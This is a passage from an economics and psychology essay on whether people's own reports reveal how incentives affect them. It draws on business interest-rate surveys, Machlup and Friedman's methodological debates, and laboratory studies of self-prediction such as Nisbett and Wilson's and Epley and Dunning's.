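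Something like this may have happened in Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Banerjee and Duflo write that the dividend, about $5,000 per household, had no adverse effect on employment. Mises Wire's *The Nobel Laureates Are Wrong* replies that the share of people with jobs stayed level, but the share working part-time rose. The researchers who studied the dividend estimated that people worked less than one hour less per week, and could not rule out that hours did not fall at all. This is weak evidence that people worked less, but it shows that counting who has a job is not enough to tell whether they did.

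A population can also respond to an incentive when its members pay no attention to it. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker imagined shoppers who choose at random. Suppose each splits exactly 100 between two goods. If every split is equally likely, shoppers spend 50 on the first good on average, which buys 50 units at a price of 1 and 25 at a price of 2. Every shopper could truthfully say "I never look at prices", and average purchases would still halve. About one shopper in four would buy more at the higher price than on a previous trip at the lower one, and could cite this as proof that prices do not matter.

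Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the result does not depend on all points being equally likely. A shopper who spends a share *a* of an income *I* on a good with price *p* buys *aI*/*p* units. Average purchases over many random choices equal the mean share times *I*/*p*, so doubling the price halves them as long as the price does not alter the shares. A careful shopper who always spent the same fraction of the budget on the good would respond the same way, and the two would look identical in sales figures. Becker concluded, in a passage Murray (2024) quotes in a post on Becker's irrational agents, that households behave "as if" they were rational and equally "as if" they were irrational.

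Becker also considered shoppers who try to keep buying what they bought before, as Peck (2004) describes. Those who bought 70 units at a price of 1 have to cut back when the price doubles, even if they intended not to, because a budget of 100 then buys at most 50 units. If the shoppers' old purchases were spread evenly between 0 and 100 units, the average falls from 50 to 37.5 or less.

As an essay on Econlib points out, Becker's argument about shoppers who choose at random works only when a change directly alters what people can afford, such as a doubling of cigarette prices. A basic income makes nothing unaffordable, so someone who picks their weekly hours at random between 0 and 60 can keep picking from the same range. The argument therefore cannot show that a basic income reduces work. The economist Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that a market also needs some people who act on purpose,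 because someone has to set prices.

The argument also does not show that people are rational. In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls Becker's paper brilliant but finds it odd to keep assuming rationality after proving the assumption unnecessary. In *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, Moscati and Tubaro survey six experiments that used Becker's random shoppers as a benchmark, and they also find the defence of rational choice weak. Neither criticism undermines the point about introspection. A shopper who looks inward and finds no interest in prices has learned nothing about whether sales fall when prices rise.

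Becker's shoppers are constrained by their budgets. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) explains a population's response by competition instead. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic moves there too, although no traveller has changed course.

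Alchian applies this to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he does not adjust his labour force. Firms that use less labour per machine now have lower costs and are more likely to survive. If 50 firms have ten workers per machine and 50 have five, and 20 of the labour-heavy firms close, the average falls from 7.5 to about 6.9, even though no manager has changed the number of workers per machine. Alchian concluded that questionnaires of the kind economists had been using could not test the theory that firms hire fewer workers when wages rise, which economists were then openly disputing. He also expected firms to copy successful ones. A manager who follows the usual practice of the trade may never think about wages, but the practice may be common because it suited the wages of the time.

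Competition of this kind needs time, a variety of firms, and losses that drive some of them out. It applies much less well to households, because working too many hours doesn't eliminate a household the way losses eliminate a firm. Alchian did not deny that people also act on purpose.

The LessWrong post *Unconscious Economics* extends the argument to individual careers, in reply to the objection "I myself, and indeed most people, wouldn't behave that way." It distinguishes incentives that people consciously pursue from incentives that reward some habits without anyone noticing and incentives that select some people over others. When a website pays by the number of views, video makers who naturally write sensational titles gain an audience and others lose theirs. Even a maker who just does more of whatever worked last time will drift towards such titles. When a company pays salespeople by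 commission, those who exaggerate earn more and win promotion, and then set policies that seem reasonable to them. The post gives examples rather than measurements, so it shows how people could respond to incentives in ways they would miss by introspection, but not how often they do.

People also copy others. A reader commenting on the post describes an argument from David Friedman's book *Law's Order* about a country that punishes burglary with a $50 fine. A child there has a rich and popular uncle who burgles houses. The child may become a burglar too without learning what the fine is, so a study that asked burglars whether the penalty influenced them might find that it had not.

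Norms can shift in the same way, and slowly enough that no one remembers changing their mind. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander mentions counties in Alabama where over a quarter of the population receives disability benefits, 50 percent more than fifteen years earlier. He suggests, without accusing the claimants of cheating, that it became normal to claim for lesser ailments, partly because claiming paid. Each claimant could honestly say they would never cheat, because the idea of what counts as cheating had changed. Alexander offers the figures as an illustration, and an ageing population or a loss of local jobs could also have raised them. He also notes that 84 percent of people in Sierra Leone say they have paid a bribe, compared with 1 percent in Japan. A Japanese official who is sure they would refuse a bribe may be right, but they learned this under Japanese customs, and Alexander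 is unsure how much punishment helps maintain those customs.

### The 2018 survey

In Banerjee and Duflo's survey, 49 percent of respondents agreed that "many people" would stop working under a basic income, while 12 percent said they would stop themselves. Banerjee and Duflo treated this difference as a puzzle, but most of the puzzle disappears because the first percentage is the share who believe that many people would stop, not a prediction that 49 percent would. One reader of Slate Star Codex compared this to asking half of a sample "Do many Americans speak Spanish?" and the other half "Do you speak Spanish?", where nobody would expect the percentages to match.

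Henderson makes the same criticism on Econlib, question by question. He thinks 12 percent is many, since it would be nearly 19 million of the roughly 156 million Americans working in 2018. On taxes, half of the respondents expected "at least some people" to stop working, and 28 percent did not say "not at all" when asked about themselves. Since 28 percent is some people, both groups can be right. Henderson would be shocked if a tax rise made so many stop, and equally shocked if nobody worked less. On moving for a job, he asks why Banerjee and Duflo compared the 32 percent of unemployed respondents who would move with the opinion of the whole sample, instead of with what the unemployed thought other people should do.

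The gap over Medicaid, 60 percent against 13, is harder to explain away. Henderson attributes it to the two halves picturing different people. Someone asked about beneficiaries thinks of a type of person, perhaps an unflattering one, while someone asked about themselves considers their own job, health and savings. Both could answer correctly. Alexander raises another possibility, that people do not like to admit they would work less or evade taxes.

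Henderson separately objects that evidence about the Alaskan dividend does not bear on incentives in the strict sense, because a basic income leaves the reward for an extra hour of work unchanged, while a tax on earnings reduces it. Similarly, a respondent who says they would keep working on a basic income has not said whether they would accept an extra shift at half the pay. Henderson's distinction is standard in economics, but the basic income answers still have some use because many people want to know whether unearned money reduces work.

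Banerjee and Duflo may still be right about how people see each other. Heath's studies are independent evidence that people exaggerate how much others care about pay. Researchers could test the idea with a survey that asks half the sample what percentage of people would stop working, and the other half the percentage chance that they themselves would stop. Both averages would then estimate the same quantity.

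### When an answer does count

One honest answer can refute a claim about everybody. If someone says that nobody would work without needing the money, a single person who would disproves this. Likewise, a single "I would stop" refutes the claim that nobody responds. If 4.1 percent of people would stop, a researcher would have to ask about 24 random people on average to find one. People do make such claims in conversation, and introspection is a fair reply to them, but it is a poor reply to an economist who uses "people respond to incentives" as shorthand for a change in an average.

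Introspection can also suggest how an incentive works. If a nurse says "I would keep my job, but I would drop the Saturday shifts," a researcher has reason to measure hours as well as employment. Manski gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign of fairness. Manski describes six kinds of proposer, who differ in whether they care about the other player's payoff and in how likely they think the other is to accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, including some who care only about their own money and fear a refusal. The offers alone cannot distinguish these four. Asking proposers what they expected would help, and another experiment could then test their answers.

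Answers from many people can show the size of a response as well as its existence. If the roughly 5,000 people in half of the 2018 sample were a simple random sample, the 12 percent who said they would stop would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Individual mistakes in opposite directions would largely cancel out, but a mistake that everyone makes would not. For example, if everyone forgot that their neighbours' habits might change too, a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

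## Interviews with workers, professionals and firms

Researchers can ask people for their reasons as well as for yes-or-no answers. Economists began doing this in earnest in the 1930s, mostly with businessmen, because economic theory made definite claims about how firms decide. According to the theory, a firm invests more when borrowing becomes cheaper, and it produces up to the point where marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) equals marginal revenue (the extra income from selling it). Managers seemed well placed to say whether they did these things, and most said they did not.

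### The Oxford inquiries

From 1936 to 1939, a group of Oxford tutors interviewed entrepreneurs about prices and investment. *Roy Harrod and the Oxford Economists' Research Group's Inquiry* (Besomi, 1998) traces the project's history. James Meade and Philip Andrews published the replies on interest rates in 1938. According to *Interview and Other Survey Techniques and the Study of Investment* (Eisner, 1957), the group consulted 37 businessmen, including manufacturers, merchants and financiers, and sent out a questionnaire before each meeting. It asked mainly whether interest rates affected spending on plant and on stocks of goods, but also about retained profits, expected prices and the state of demand. Most of the businessmen said that interest rates did not directly affect their investment.

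In February 1939 Andrews sent a questionnaire to 1,308 businesses. He asked managing directors which of half a dozen factors, all related to interest or the availability of money, had ever affected their spending on extensions, repairs or stocks. Only 313 replied, and most of them reported no effect. The directors were answering from memory, and they had hardly seen the incentive change for almost seven years, because the Bank of England had kept its lending rate at 2 percent since the middle of 1932.

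Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported on pricing in 1939, after interviews with 38 businessmen. Most did not try to estimate how sales would respond to a different price, or compare marginal cost with marginal revenue. They took the direct cost of a unit, added a percentage for overheads and another for a customary profit, and charged the total, which Hall and Hitch called the "full cost" price. According to the summary by Nitzan (1992), the businessmen used imprecise rules of thumb and were "quite indifferent" to maximising profit.

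Hall and Hitch also asked why firms kept to this price. The businessmen said that if they raised it, competitors would not follow and customers would leave, and if they cut it, competitors would match the cut and nobody would gain. From these answers Hall and Hitch built a theory of why prices stay put when demand shifts a little. The businessmen had thought carefully about what a price change would cost them, though they may have been indifferent to the textbook's calculation.

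### Lester's employers and Machlup's driver

In 1946 the labour economist Richard Lester tested the theoretical prediction that firms hire fewer workers when wages rise. He sent questionnaires to several hundred manufacturers in the American South, where wages were rising towards northern levels, and received 56 usable replies. He asked what had mattered most to the number of people they employed, and how they would adjust to higher wages. Firms put demand for their products far ahead of wages. In response to higher wages, they tended to prefer better management, labour-saving machinery and more sales effort to cutting output. Many reported that their costs per unit fell until the plant was nearly at full capacity, whereas the textbook firm stops hiring because its costs are rising. Lester concluded that marginal analysis was a poor guide to employment.

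Fritz Machlup, an Austrian-born economist, replied the same year. He pointed out that "demand" was an answer consistent with the theory, since the value of an extra worker depends on what the firm can get for the worker's output. His best-known argument is about how much people can report of their own decisions. A driver is stuck behind a lorry on a two-lane road and another car is approaching. If the lorry is travelling at 40 miles an hour and both cars at 60, and the driver has to gain 200 feet on the lorry to get past, overtaking takes about seven seconds, during which the two cars together cover about 1,200 feet. A driver who overtakes safely has allowed for this without calculating it, and might say only that there seemed to be room. An engineer could still use the calculation to predict that drivers will hang back when the road is wet or the gap is shorter.

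Machlup thought managers "size up" wages and sales without exact calculation. According to his Econlib biography, he held that economists assume profit maximisation to predict how a firm will react to a change in demand or costs, not everything it does. Some later interviews are consistent with his account. Williams (1970) found no explicit marginal analysis among the entrepreneurs in his study, but many roughly compared what an extra order would cost with what it would bring in.

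Overtaking is a favourable example, however, because people do it often and learn within seconds whether they judged the gap correctly. A firm that builds a factory may wait ten years to find out whether it was worth the money, and by then so much else has changed that the firm can learn little about the decision from the result.

Machlup's defence also threatens to make the theory untestable. He held that the costs and revenues that matter are the ones the manager expects, not the ones an accountant later records. That is reasonable, because nobody can act on figures they do not have. But if a mill owner hires more workers after a wage rise, a defender can always say that the owner must have expected better sales. Machlup himself saw a related danger, that if profit includes anything a businessman happens to enjoy, the claim that businessmen maximise profit becomes true by definition. An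 economist can avoid both problems by committing to a prediction in advance, for example that mills where wages rose will hire fewer people than similar mills where they did not, and accepting the result. Testing that prediction requires employment records, which neither Lester's questionnaire nor Machlup's example of the driver provides.

### Friedman's billiard player

Milton Friedman generalized the argument in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", arguing that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions come true, not by whether its assumptions describe how people actually think. His example was an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the geometry and could solve the equations of motion. Asked how he does it, the player may say that he just figures it out, and that he rubs a rabbit's foot to be sure. Friedman thought a businessman's statement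 that he prices at average cost was about as unhelpful. He allowed that questionnaires could suggest new hypotheses, especially where a prediction had failed, but called them "almost entirely useless" for testing a hypothesis.

He expected firms to behave as if they calculated because competition removes those that do not. This argument is close to Alchian's and has the same limits.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman answered Friedman in "Why Look under the Hood?" (1992) with the example of someone buying a used car, who wants to know only whether it will run well. On Friedman's reasoning, a road test should be enough and opening the bonnet is a waste of time. Hausman argued that the state of the engine is evidence of how the car will run next winter and on roads it has not yet travelled.

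The same problem arises when a firm prices by a rule of thumb. Suppose a jam maker spends £2 on each jar and always adds 50 percent, charging £3. Suppose 50 percent also happens to be the most profitable markup, because a 1 percent rise in price loses about 3 percent of sales. If more expensive sugar raises the cost to £2.40, both the rule and the profit calculation give a price of £3.60. An economist who watched the firm through ten years of changing sugar prices could not tell which one it used. Then a rival opens, and a 1 percent rise in price now loses 5 percent of sales. The most profitable markup falls to 25 percent, so at the old cost of £2 the calculation gives £2.50, while the rule still gives £3.

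If the owner had said in an interview that "we always add half", the economist would have known that the theory's record might not carry over to this case. But the owner may not know how long they would keep to the rule while losing customers. Friedman's argument therefore works best when conditions stay within the range where the theory has already been tested, and questions about changed incentives often concern conditions outside that range.

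### Counting the "no effect" answers

William H. White re-examined the interest-rate surveys in the *American Economic Review* in 1956. He asked how many firms could answer "no effect" while the total effect was still sizeable, and concluded that the surveys had not shown investment to be insensitive to interest. The total effect depends on how many firms respond and on how much each changes its spending, but the surveys had asked only whether firms responded. If all firms are the same size, the rise in total investment equals the share of firms that respond times their average increase. The following table shows what a 7 percent rise in total investment would require.

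| Firms answering "no effect" | Average increase the other firms would need for a 7% total rise |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 65% | 20% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 140% |

Even the bottom row is possible, because investment comes in lumps. A firm that builds a second plant can easily more than double its spending for a year. Eisner, who interviewed executives of very large American manufacturers in 1951 and 1952, made the same point about marginal firms. He wrote that the traditional role of the interest rate could survive even if only 5 percent of firms paid any attention to it, and warned against settling theory by "a meaningless majority vote."

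Eisner also argued that, even if every firm responded, managers could correctly explain their own investment without revealing what changes total investment. In his example, firms gain and lose sales to one another, often by 10 percent a year, while total sales stay constant, and interest rates sometimes fall from 5 percent to 4.5 percent for everyone. Managers asked why their investment changed will correctly cite sales and may not mention interest. But the sales effects cancel out across firms, so only interest can change total investment. He compared this with asking applicants why medical schools accepted or rejected them. They will rightly mention grades and letters of recommendation, but these don't explain why the schools admitted 8,000 students that year instead of 10,000, which depends on the number of places.

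Eisner objected to concluding from what managers said that interest rates were unimportant. He did not claim that they were important, and he thought changes in total sales were a major cause of changes in total investment.

Some of the answers in these surveys were also unreliable. The publisher McGraw-Hill asked American manufacturers each year how far ahead they planned their investment. Among those that planned more than a year ahead, 43 percent said at the start of 1952 that their plans covered five years, but only 14 percent said so a year later. McGraw-Hill offered no explanation, and Eisner wondered how seriously to take the replies. Managers may also supply formulas and calculations because they sense that an economist wants to hear them. The economist Michael Gort, who interviewed executives of 25 electricity companies in 1950, guarded against this by also reading the internal records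 of 14 of the companies.

Firms' ordinary plans predict their behavior better than their explanations do. Since the late 1940s, American government agencies had asked firms how much they planned to invest and later recorded what they spent. Natrella, who worked on these surveys at the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in 1957 that individual firms' predictions were often far off but that the errors largely offset one another. Over eleven periods, manufacturers as a group were wrong only twice about whether their spending would rise or fall. These firms were predicting spending they had already begun to arrange, under conditions they mostly expected to continue.

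Firms' answers to McGraw-Hill deserved less trust when the questions were about conditions the firms did not expect. In late 1952 manufacturers planned to invest about $9.3 billion a year in 1954–56, and said they would invest at least $6.0 billion a year even if their sales fell substantially. McGraw-Hill concluded that a recession would cut investment by no more than a third. Eisner doubted this because he suspected that McGraw-Hill had assumed that what was true of one firm would be true of all firms at once. A machine-tool maker can imagine its sales falling by a fifth, but in a recession its customers would also cut their investment, and its sales might fall by half.

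### Solicitors, accountants and the taxman

In a study published in 1957, the American economist George Break interviewed 306 solicitors and accountants in private practice in England about the effect of taxes on their work. They largely chose their own hours, often paid high rates of tax, and understood the tax system better than almost anyone else, so they should have noticed if a tax on earnings discouraged work.

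Most of the people Break interviewed reported that tax had no effect on how much they worked. A little more than a tenth said that it made them work less, and about a tenth said that it made them work more. Economists expect both reactions, because a tax on earnings lowers the reward for an extra hour, which is a reason to work less, but also leaves people poorer, which is a reason to work more. Break concluded that the net effect was small. His interviews are more informative than the Oxford ones about the direction of the effect, because he asked about both increases and decreases in work and found real changes in each direction.

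These interviews are still weak evidence about the size of the effect. If the tenth who worked more each added two hours a week, and those who worked less each dropped six, the changes would not cancel out. People in private practice may also misjudge how tax affected their hours, because they have to imagine how long they would have worked under a tax system they had never experienced.

The British government drew more from Break's study than it could support. When a member of Parliament asked for the research behind the Treasury's view that there was no evidence that tax deterred overtime or salaried work, the minister listed four studies, including Break's (Hansard, 1967). But Break's study covered self-employed solicitors, who are not salaried and do not work overtime for a wage. Another of the four covered 32 operatives in one engineering shop, too few to rule out an effect of a few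 percent even if all of them had honestly reported no change. Three years later, a different minister said only that he knew of no evidence that "would lead to a firm conclusion" (Hansard, 1970).

### Finance chiefs and German firms

Economists have since returned to the Oxford question with larger samples. In the third quarter of 2012, Steven Sharpe and Gustavo Suarez, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, added questions to a survey of chief financial officers and received more than 500 responses (Sharpe and Suarez 2013). They asked how much borrowing costs would have to change for a firm to alter its investment over the next year. Sixty-eight percent of firms said no fall would change their plans, and 37 percent said no rise would. *Why Isn't Business Investment More Sensitive to Interest Rates?* (Sharpe and Suarez 2021), the published version, describes most firms as extremely insensitive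 to cuts and only modestly more responsive to increases. The most common reason firms gave was that they had plenty of cash.

The Federal Reserve's policy rate was 0.14 percent at the time, so a firm that needed low-interest loans to justify a project could already get them. Like the Oxford businessmen of 1939, the finance chiefs had lived with low rates for years. Sharpe and Suarez did not ask how much each firm would change its investment, so their percentages cannot be used to calculate the total change.

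In *The Impact of Interest*, Best, Born and Menkhoff (2026) surveyed 3,295 German firms in December 2023, just after a steep rise in interest rates. They used a long-running monthly survey that owners or top executives usually answer. They asked each firm to imagine that loan rates over the next two years would be lower than it expected by a randomly chosen 0.5, 1, 3 or 4 percentage points, and that its competitors would get the same cut but nothing else would change. Firms that already planned to invest then gave the percentage by which they would change their plans.

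About 65 percent of these firms said they would change nothing after a one-point cut. The others would raise investment by around 20 percent, which made the average across all the firms about 7 percent. As in the 65 percent row of the table above, the overall effect was substantial even though a clear majority answered "no effect". Larger firms were less likely to adjust, so the effect on the country's total investment may be smaller than this average. A four-point cut produced only about twice the response of a one-point cut, so multiplying the one-point answer by four would have given about double the actual figure.

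Best and colleagues checked these answers against firms' past behavior in two ways. They asked the same firms whether they had cut investment because of the 2022–23 rise in interest rates, when the average rate on new business loans rose by about four points. Only 20 percent had, but their average cut was 41.5 percent, which is equivalent to 8.6 percent across all firms. Firms that said they would raise investment in the hypothetical case were more likely to have cut it when rates rose, with a correlation of 0.30. The correlation between the sizes of the two changes across all firms was 0.39. However, both answers came from the same questionnaire, so some of the agreement could reflect managers' wish to seem consistent.

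The other check is harder to explain away because it uses production reports that firms made long before anyone asked them the hypothetical question. Many manufacturers in the survey had been reporting each month whether their production had risen or fallen, in some cases for decades. Best and colleagues compared 439 of them after unexpected changes in the European Central Bank's interest rate between 1999 and 2021. About eleven months after an unexpected cut, the firms that said in 2023 that they would respond had reported increases in production roughly 50 percent more often than the firms that said they would not. Because these reports cover production rather than investment and predate the answers, they show that the answers reflect a lasting trait of the firm, but not that the answers forecast what it will do next. As evidence on forecasting, Best and colleagues cite a companion survey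 in which firms on average invest as much as they plan, but those plans are for expected conditions.

### What managers know and what they leave out

The German firms that said they would not change their investment also explained why in their own words, and other records support some of their explanations. The most common, given by 37 percent, was that they had enough money of their own. These firms did hold more cash than firms that would change their investment, by about 8 percent of total assets. Another 22 percent said that interest rates did not decide their investment because they bought what capacity or technology required, and their plants were busier than usual. A further 17 percent said they had no more projects worth doing. When the imagined interest rate cut was small, many said their plans were already fixed, which the Oxford businessmen might have said too.

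How well a firm's "no" predicted its behavior depended on the reason it gave. After past interest-rate cuts, firms with plenty of cash and firms that said interest rates did not determine their decisions had raised production less than firms that said they would respond. Firms with no worthwhile projects had raised it about as much as those that said they would respond. Best and colleagues suggest that a shortage of projects is temporary, so a firm with none in 2023 may have had several in 2005. A researcher who recorded only "no" would have grouped all three kinds of firm together.

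Interviews are also good for finding out what rules of thumb people use and what they pay attention to. About two-thirds of the German firms had no explicit hurdle rate, the minimum return a project needs for approval. Most of those that had one would not change it even if loan rates fell by four points. Yet some firms that would keep the same hurdle rate would still invest more, so the official rule did not fully describe their decisions. In June 2025, 63 percent of 2,041 firms said that they did not discuss changes in the central bank's interest rate when planning investment, which is direct evidence of inattention that spending records could not have provided.

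Those firms may still be affected by interest rates. Best and colleagues estimate that when the central bank's actions lower firms' borrowing costs by one percentage point, corporate investment rises by about 15 percent in the first year, roughly twice what the firms' answers imply. The estimate is imprecise, but one would expect a difference in this direction, because the firms had to imagine cheaper loans with everything else unchanged, while in reality cheaper loans also lead their customers to spend more. A manager who never thinks about interest rates may notice the extra orders, buy another machine to fill them, and truthfully tell an interviewer that demand was the reason.

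## Laboratory comparisons of self-prediction, conduct and predictions about others

An interviewer usually cannot tell how much a manager's explanation leaves out, because nobody knows what the firm would have done in other circumstances. Experimenters can find out by changing one thing for some people but not others, comparing what the two groups do, and checking the result against what people said about themselves.

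### Explaining a choice already made

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test in which interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered.

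In another experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The files varied five factors, including whether the applicant was physically attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how much each factor had influenced each judgement. Nisbett and Bellows measured the real influence by comparing readers of different files. For intelligence, the readers' accounts matched it almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. For the other three judgements the correlations were -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so the readers had almost no idea what had influenced those judgements.

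Other women, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person. Their guesses closely resembled the readers' accounts, and were just as accurate for intelligence and just as poor for the other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgements by applying a general theory of what usually influences such judgements, which anyone from the same culture could apply, rather than by observing what happened in their minds. Most people learn that good grades are a sign of intelligence, but few learn that they tend to rate a person more favourably when they expect to meet them.

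This matters for incentives because the women who saw no file were making predictions. If people who have just made a judgement know no more about its causes than people who only imagine making it, imagining a new situation is unlikely to reveal how it would affect them. Nisbett and Wilson found the same in an experiment with an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. They cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies, which made no difference to the extract's emotional impact. Of those who read the description, 86 percent said it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted it would have.

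People can also be wrong about what a prediction is based on. Nisbett and Wilson asked 75 students how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment, and told some of them that the shocks would do no permanent damage. This reassurance had no effect on the predictions, but most of the students who received it said it had influenced theirs.

### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978. In their abstract, reproduced on PhilArchive, they object that Nisbett and Wilson used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute. They also reanalysed the job applicant experiment and found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own mental processes. A weakness of the experiment is that each correlation compares only five factors, so a correlation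 of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.86 to 0.90.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also accepted that the knit of the stockings may have mattered more than position to a shopper who mentioned it, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson wrote that their 1977 claims had gone too far.

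*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection, that the shoppers were wrong about the causes of their decision, while introspection is about the decision process itself. If so, the stocking study is not evidence against introspection. But this defence does not help someone who uses introspection to judge the effect of an incentive, because "Would higher pay make me work more?" is a question about causes.

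The stocking experiment is also a poor guide to incentives because pay is usually both noticeable and a plausible explanation for behavior, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report such causes correctly. People are unlikely to overlook a doubled wage as they overlooked the position of the stockings. They are more likely to have the wrong theory of how money affects them. Later experiments found that people often apply different theories to themselves and to others, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson assumed.

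### Predicting generosity

In 2000 the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported that people overestimate their own generosity but judge other people's fairly well. Before a charity sale of daffodils at Cornell University, they asked students whether they would buy a flower and how many of their peers would. They also paid people $5 for taking part in an experiment and asked how much of the money they and others would give after hearing a charity appeal. Then they made the appeal to a new group and recorded how much its members gave. The table gives their results and those of two similar studies, as reported in Dunning's *The paradox of knowing* (2013) and Haidt's *The Faults of Others* (2006).

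| Behaviour | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Gift to charity out of $5 | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |
| Cooperating with a partner in a game for money | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

Predictions about others were also too high in every row, but the error was at most about a third as large as the error about oneself.

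Part of the difference may come from the form of the questions. Students estimated the percentage of others who would buy a daffodil, but only said whether they would buy one themselves. By Manski's arithmetic, if 83 percent say "yes", the share who buy can be anywhere from 41.5 to 91.5 percent even when all of them know their own chances. The actual share, 43 percent, is just inside this range, but it would require almost everyone who said "yes" to have had only about a 52 percent chance of buying, which is hard to believe. The charity appeal avoids this problem because people predicted an amount both for themselves and for others. They overestimated their own gifts by about 60 percent and other people's by 20 percent.

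Epley and Dunning proposed that people predict others' behavior from base rates, meaning how often people in general do something, but predict their own from their intentions. In their test, as Haidt describes it, they told a new group about the charity appeal and asked for the same two predictions. They then showed the group the actual gifts, one at a time, and let them revise their answers. People lowered their estimates of what others would give but did not change their predictions about themselves.

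Any one of them could have been right to expect to give more than average, since some people are more generous than others, but they could not all have been right, because a group cannot give more than its own average. A student who learns that most people gave little should at least consider that most of them had probably expected to give more.

People might still know better than others whether they in particular will act. Someone who says they will vote may be too confident and yet much more likely to vote than someone who says they won't. Dunning reports that people's predictions about their own voting had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they voted, compared with 0.48 for predictions by peers who knew only five facts about them, such as how interested they were in the election. People who know someone well can predict better than that person does. For example, roommates and parents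 predicted how long students' romances would last better than the students did.

Dunning calls this way of thinking "misguided exceptionalism". People recognise that circumstances and weakness constrain what others do, but think their own actions follow from their plans and character. So an official who is sure they would refuse a bribe may still estimate quite well how many colleagues would take one.

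Later experiments by Nadav Klein and Epley, described in Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*, found that people think themselves less bad than others, but not necessarily more virtuous. Statements such as "I would not cheat on my taxes" may therefore be especially flattering. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports that people from individualist cultures overestimated how generously they would act, while people from collectivist cultures, which put more weight on social roles and group harmony, were generally more accurate. In one of the studies, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children. A week later, Spanish children gave about as many as they had predicted, while British children gave far fewer.

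### Foreseeing the force of a situation

To predict how they would respond to a changed incentive, people have to judge how their behaviour would differ between two situations. Emily Balcetis and Dunning tested this ability in 2013. They told students about an experiment in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces, and asked whether they would help pick up the pieces if they were alone and if they were in a group of three. Psychologists have long known that people help less when others are present, because each person takes the others' hesitation as a reason to do nothing.

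| | Alone | In a group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for themselves | about 90% | about 90% | none |
| Predicted for others | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| Actual | 50% | 23% | 27 points |

The students' predictions about others were too high in both situations, but the predicted difference between the situations was nearly right. Their predictions about themselves missed the effect completely. According to The Psychologist, the other two parts of the research concerned whether people give to charity when they are in a good or bad mood, and whether they cheat on a quiz when nobody can identify them. Again, the students allowed for the circumstances when predicting others' behaviour but not their own.

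Bibb Latané and John Darley got different results in their original research on helping, which Nisbett and Wilson describe. They also told people about their experiments and asked for predictions, and these people said that the presence of others would affect neither their own behaviour nor anyone else's. People are therefore not always good at judging how a situation affects others. The later students may have judged this better because the effect had become well known, but this is a guess.

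Dunning also describes a study by Koehler, White and John (2011) that tested something closer to an incentive, a service that gave people savings tips and monitored their finances. People thought the service would do almost nothing to help them stay within their own budget, because they believed that depended on how much they wanted to save. They thought it would make other people 17 percent more likely to succeed. When the researchers assigned people to the service at random, it raised their chance of success by about 11 percent. People had underestimated the effect on themselves and overestimated it for others, but their predictions about others were closer to the actual effect.

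### Beliefs about what money does to other people

People like to think they would be generous and helpful, but they take a less flattering view of other people's interest in money, as the 2018 survey also found. In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported asking students whether they would give blood, either for $15 or for nothing. A little over 60 percent said they would do it for nothing, and the payment raised that share by about ten points. But the students guessed that the payment would nearly double the share of their peers willing to donate, from about a third to about 60 percent.

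Heath's extrinsic incentives bias is a similar finding about work. Heath discusses a survey of almost 500 prospective lawyers, 64 percent of whom said they were entering the law because it appealed to them intellectually or had always interested them. Only 12 percent thought this was true of their peers, and 62 percent thought their peers were doing it for the money.

Miller and Ratner compared students' beliefs about others with what the students said about themselves, and Heath compared beliefs about other people's motives with the motives those people reported. Neither compared beliefs with conduct. If people understate how much money matters to them, their peers' guesses may be more accurate than these comparisons suggest. For example, if $15 raises blood donation by 20 points, the students who reported a ten-point effect on themselves and guessed nearly 30 for others were about equally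 wrong in both estimates.

The students probably overstated their willingness to give blood without pay. *On the psychology of self-prediction* lists blood donation, saving and healthy behaviour among the many good or intended acts that people overpredict. Such overstatement makes the effect of pay look smaller than it is, because anyone who has already said they would give blood for nothing can't also report that $15 would persuade them. Similarly, people who overstate how willingly they would work if they didn't need the money will understate how much the wage matters to them. Miller and Ratner's result shows that people see themselves and others differently, but only trials with real donors can show which view is more accurate.

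### Underestimating engagement without pay

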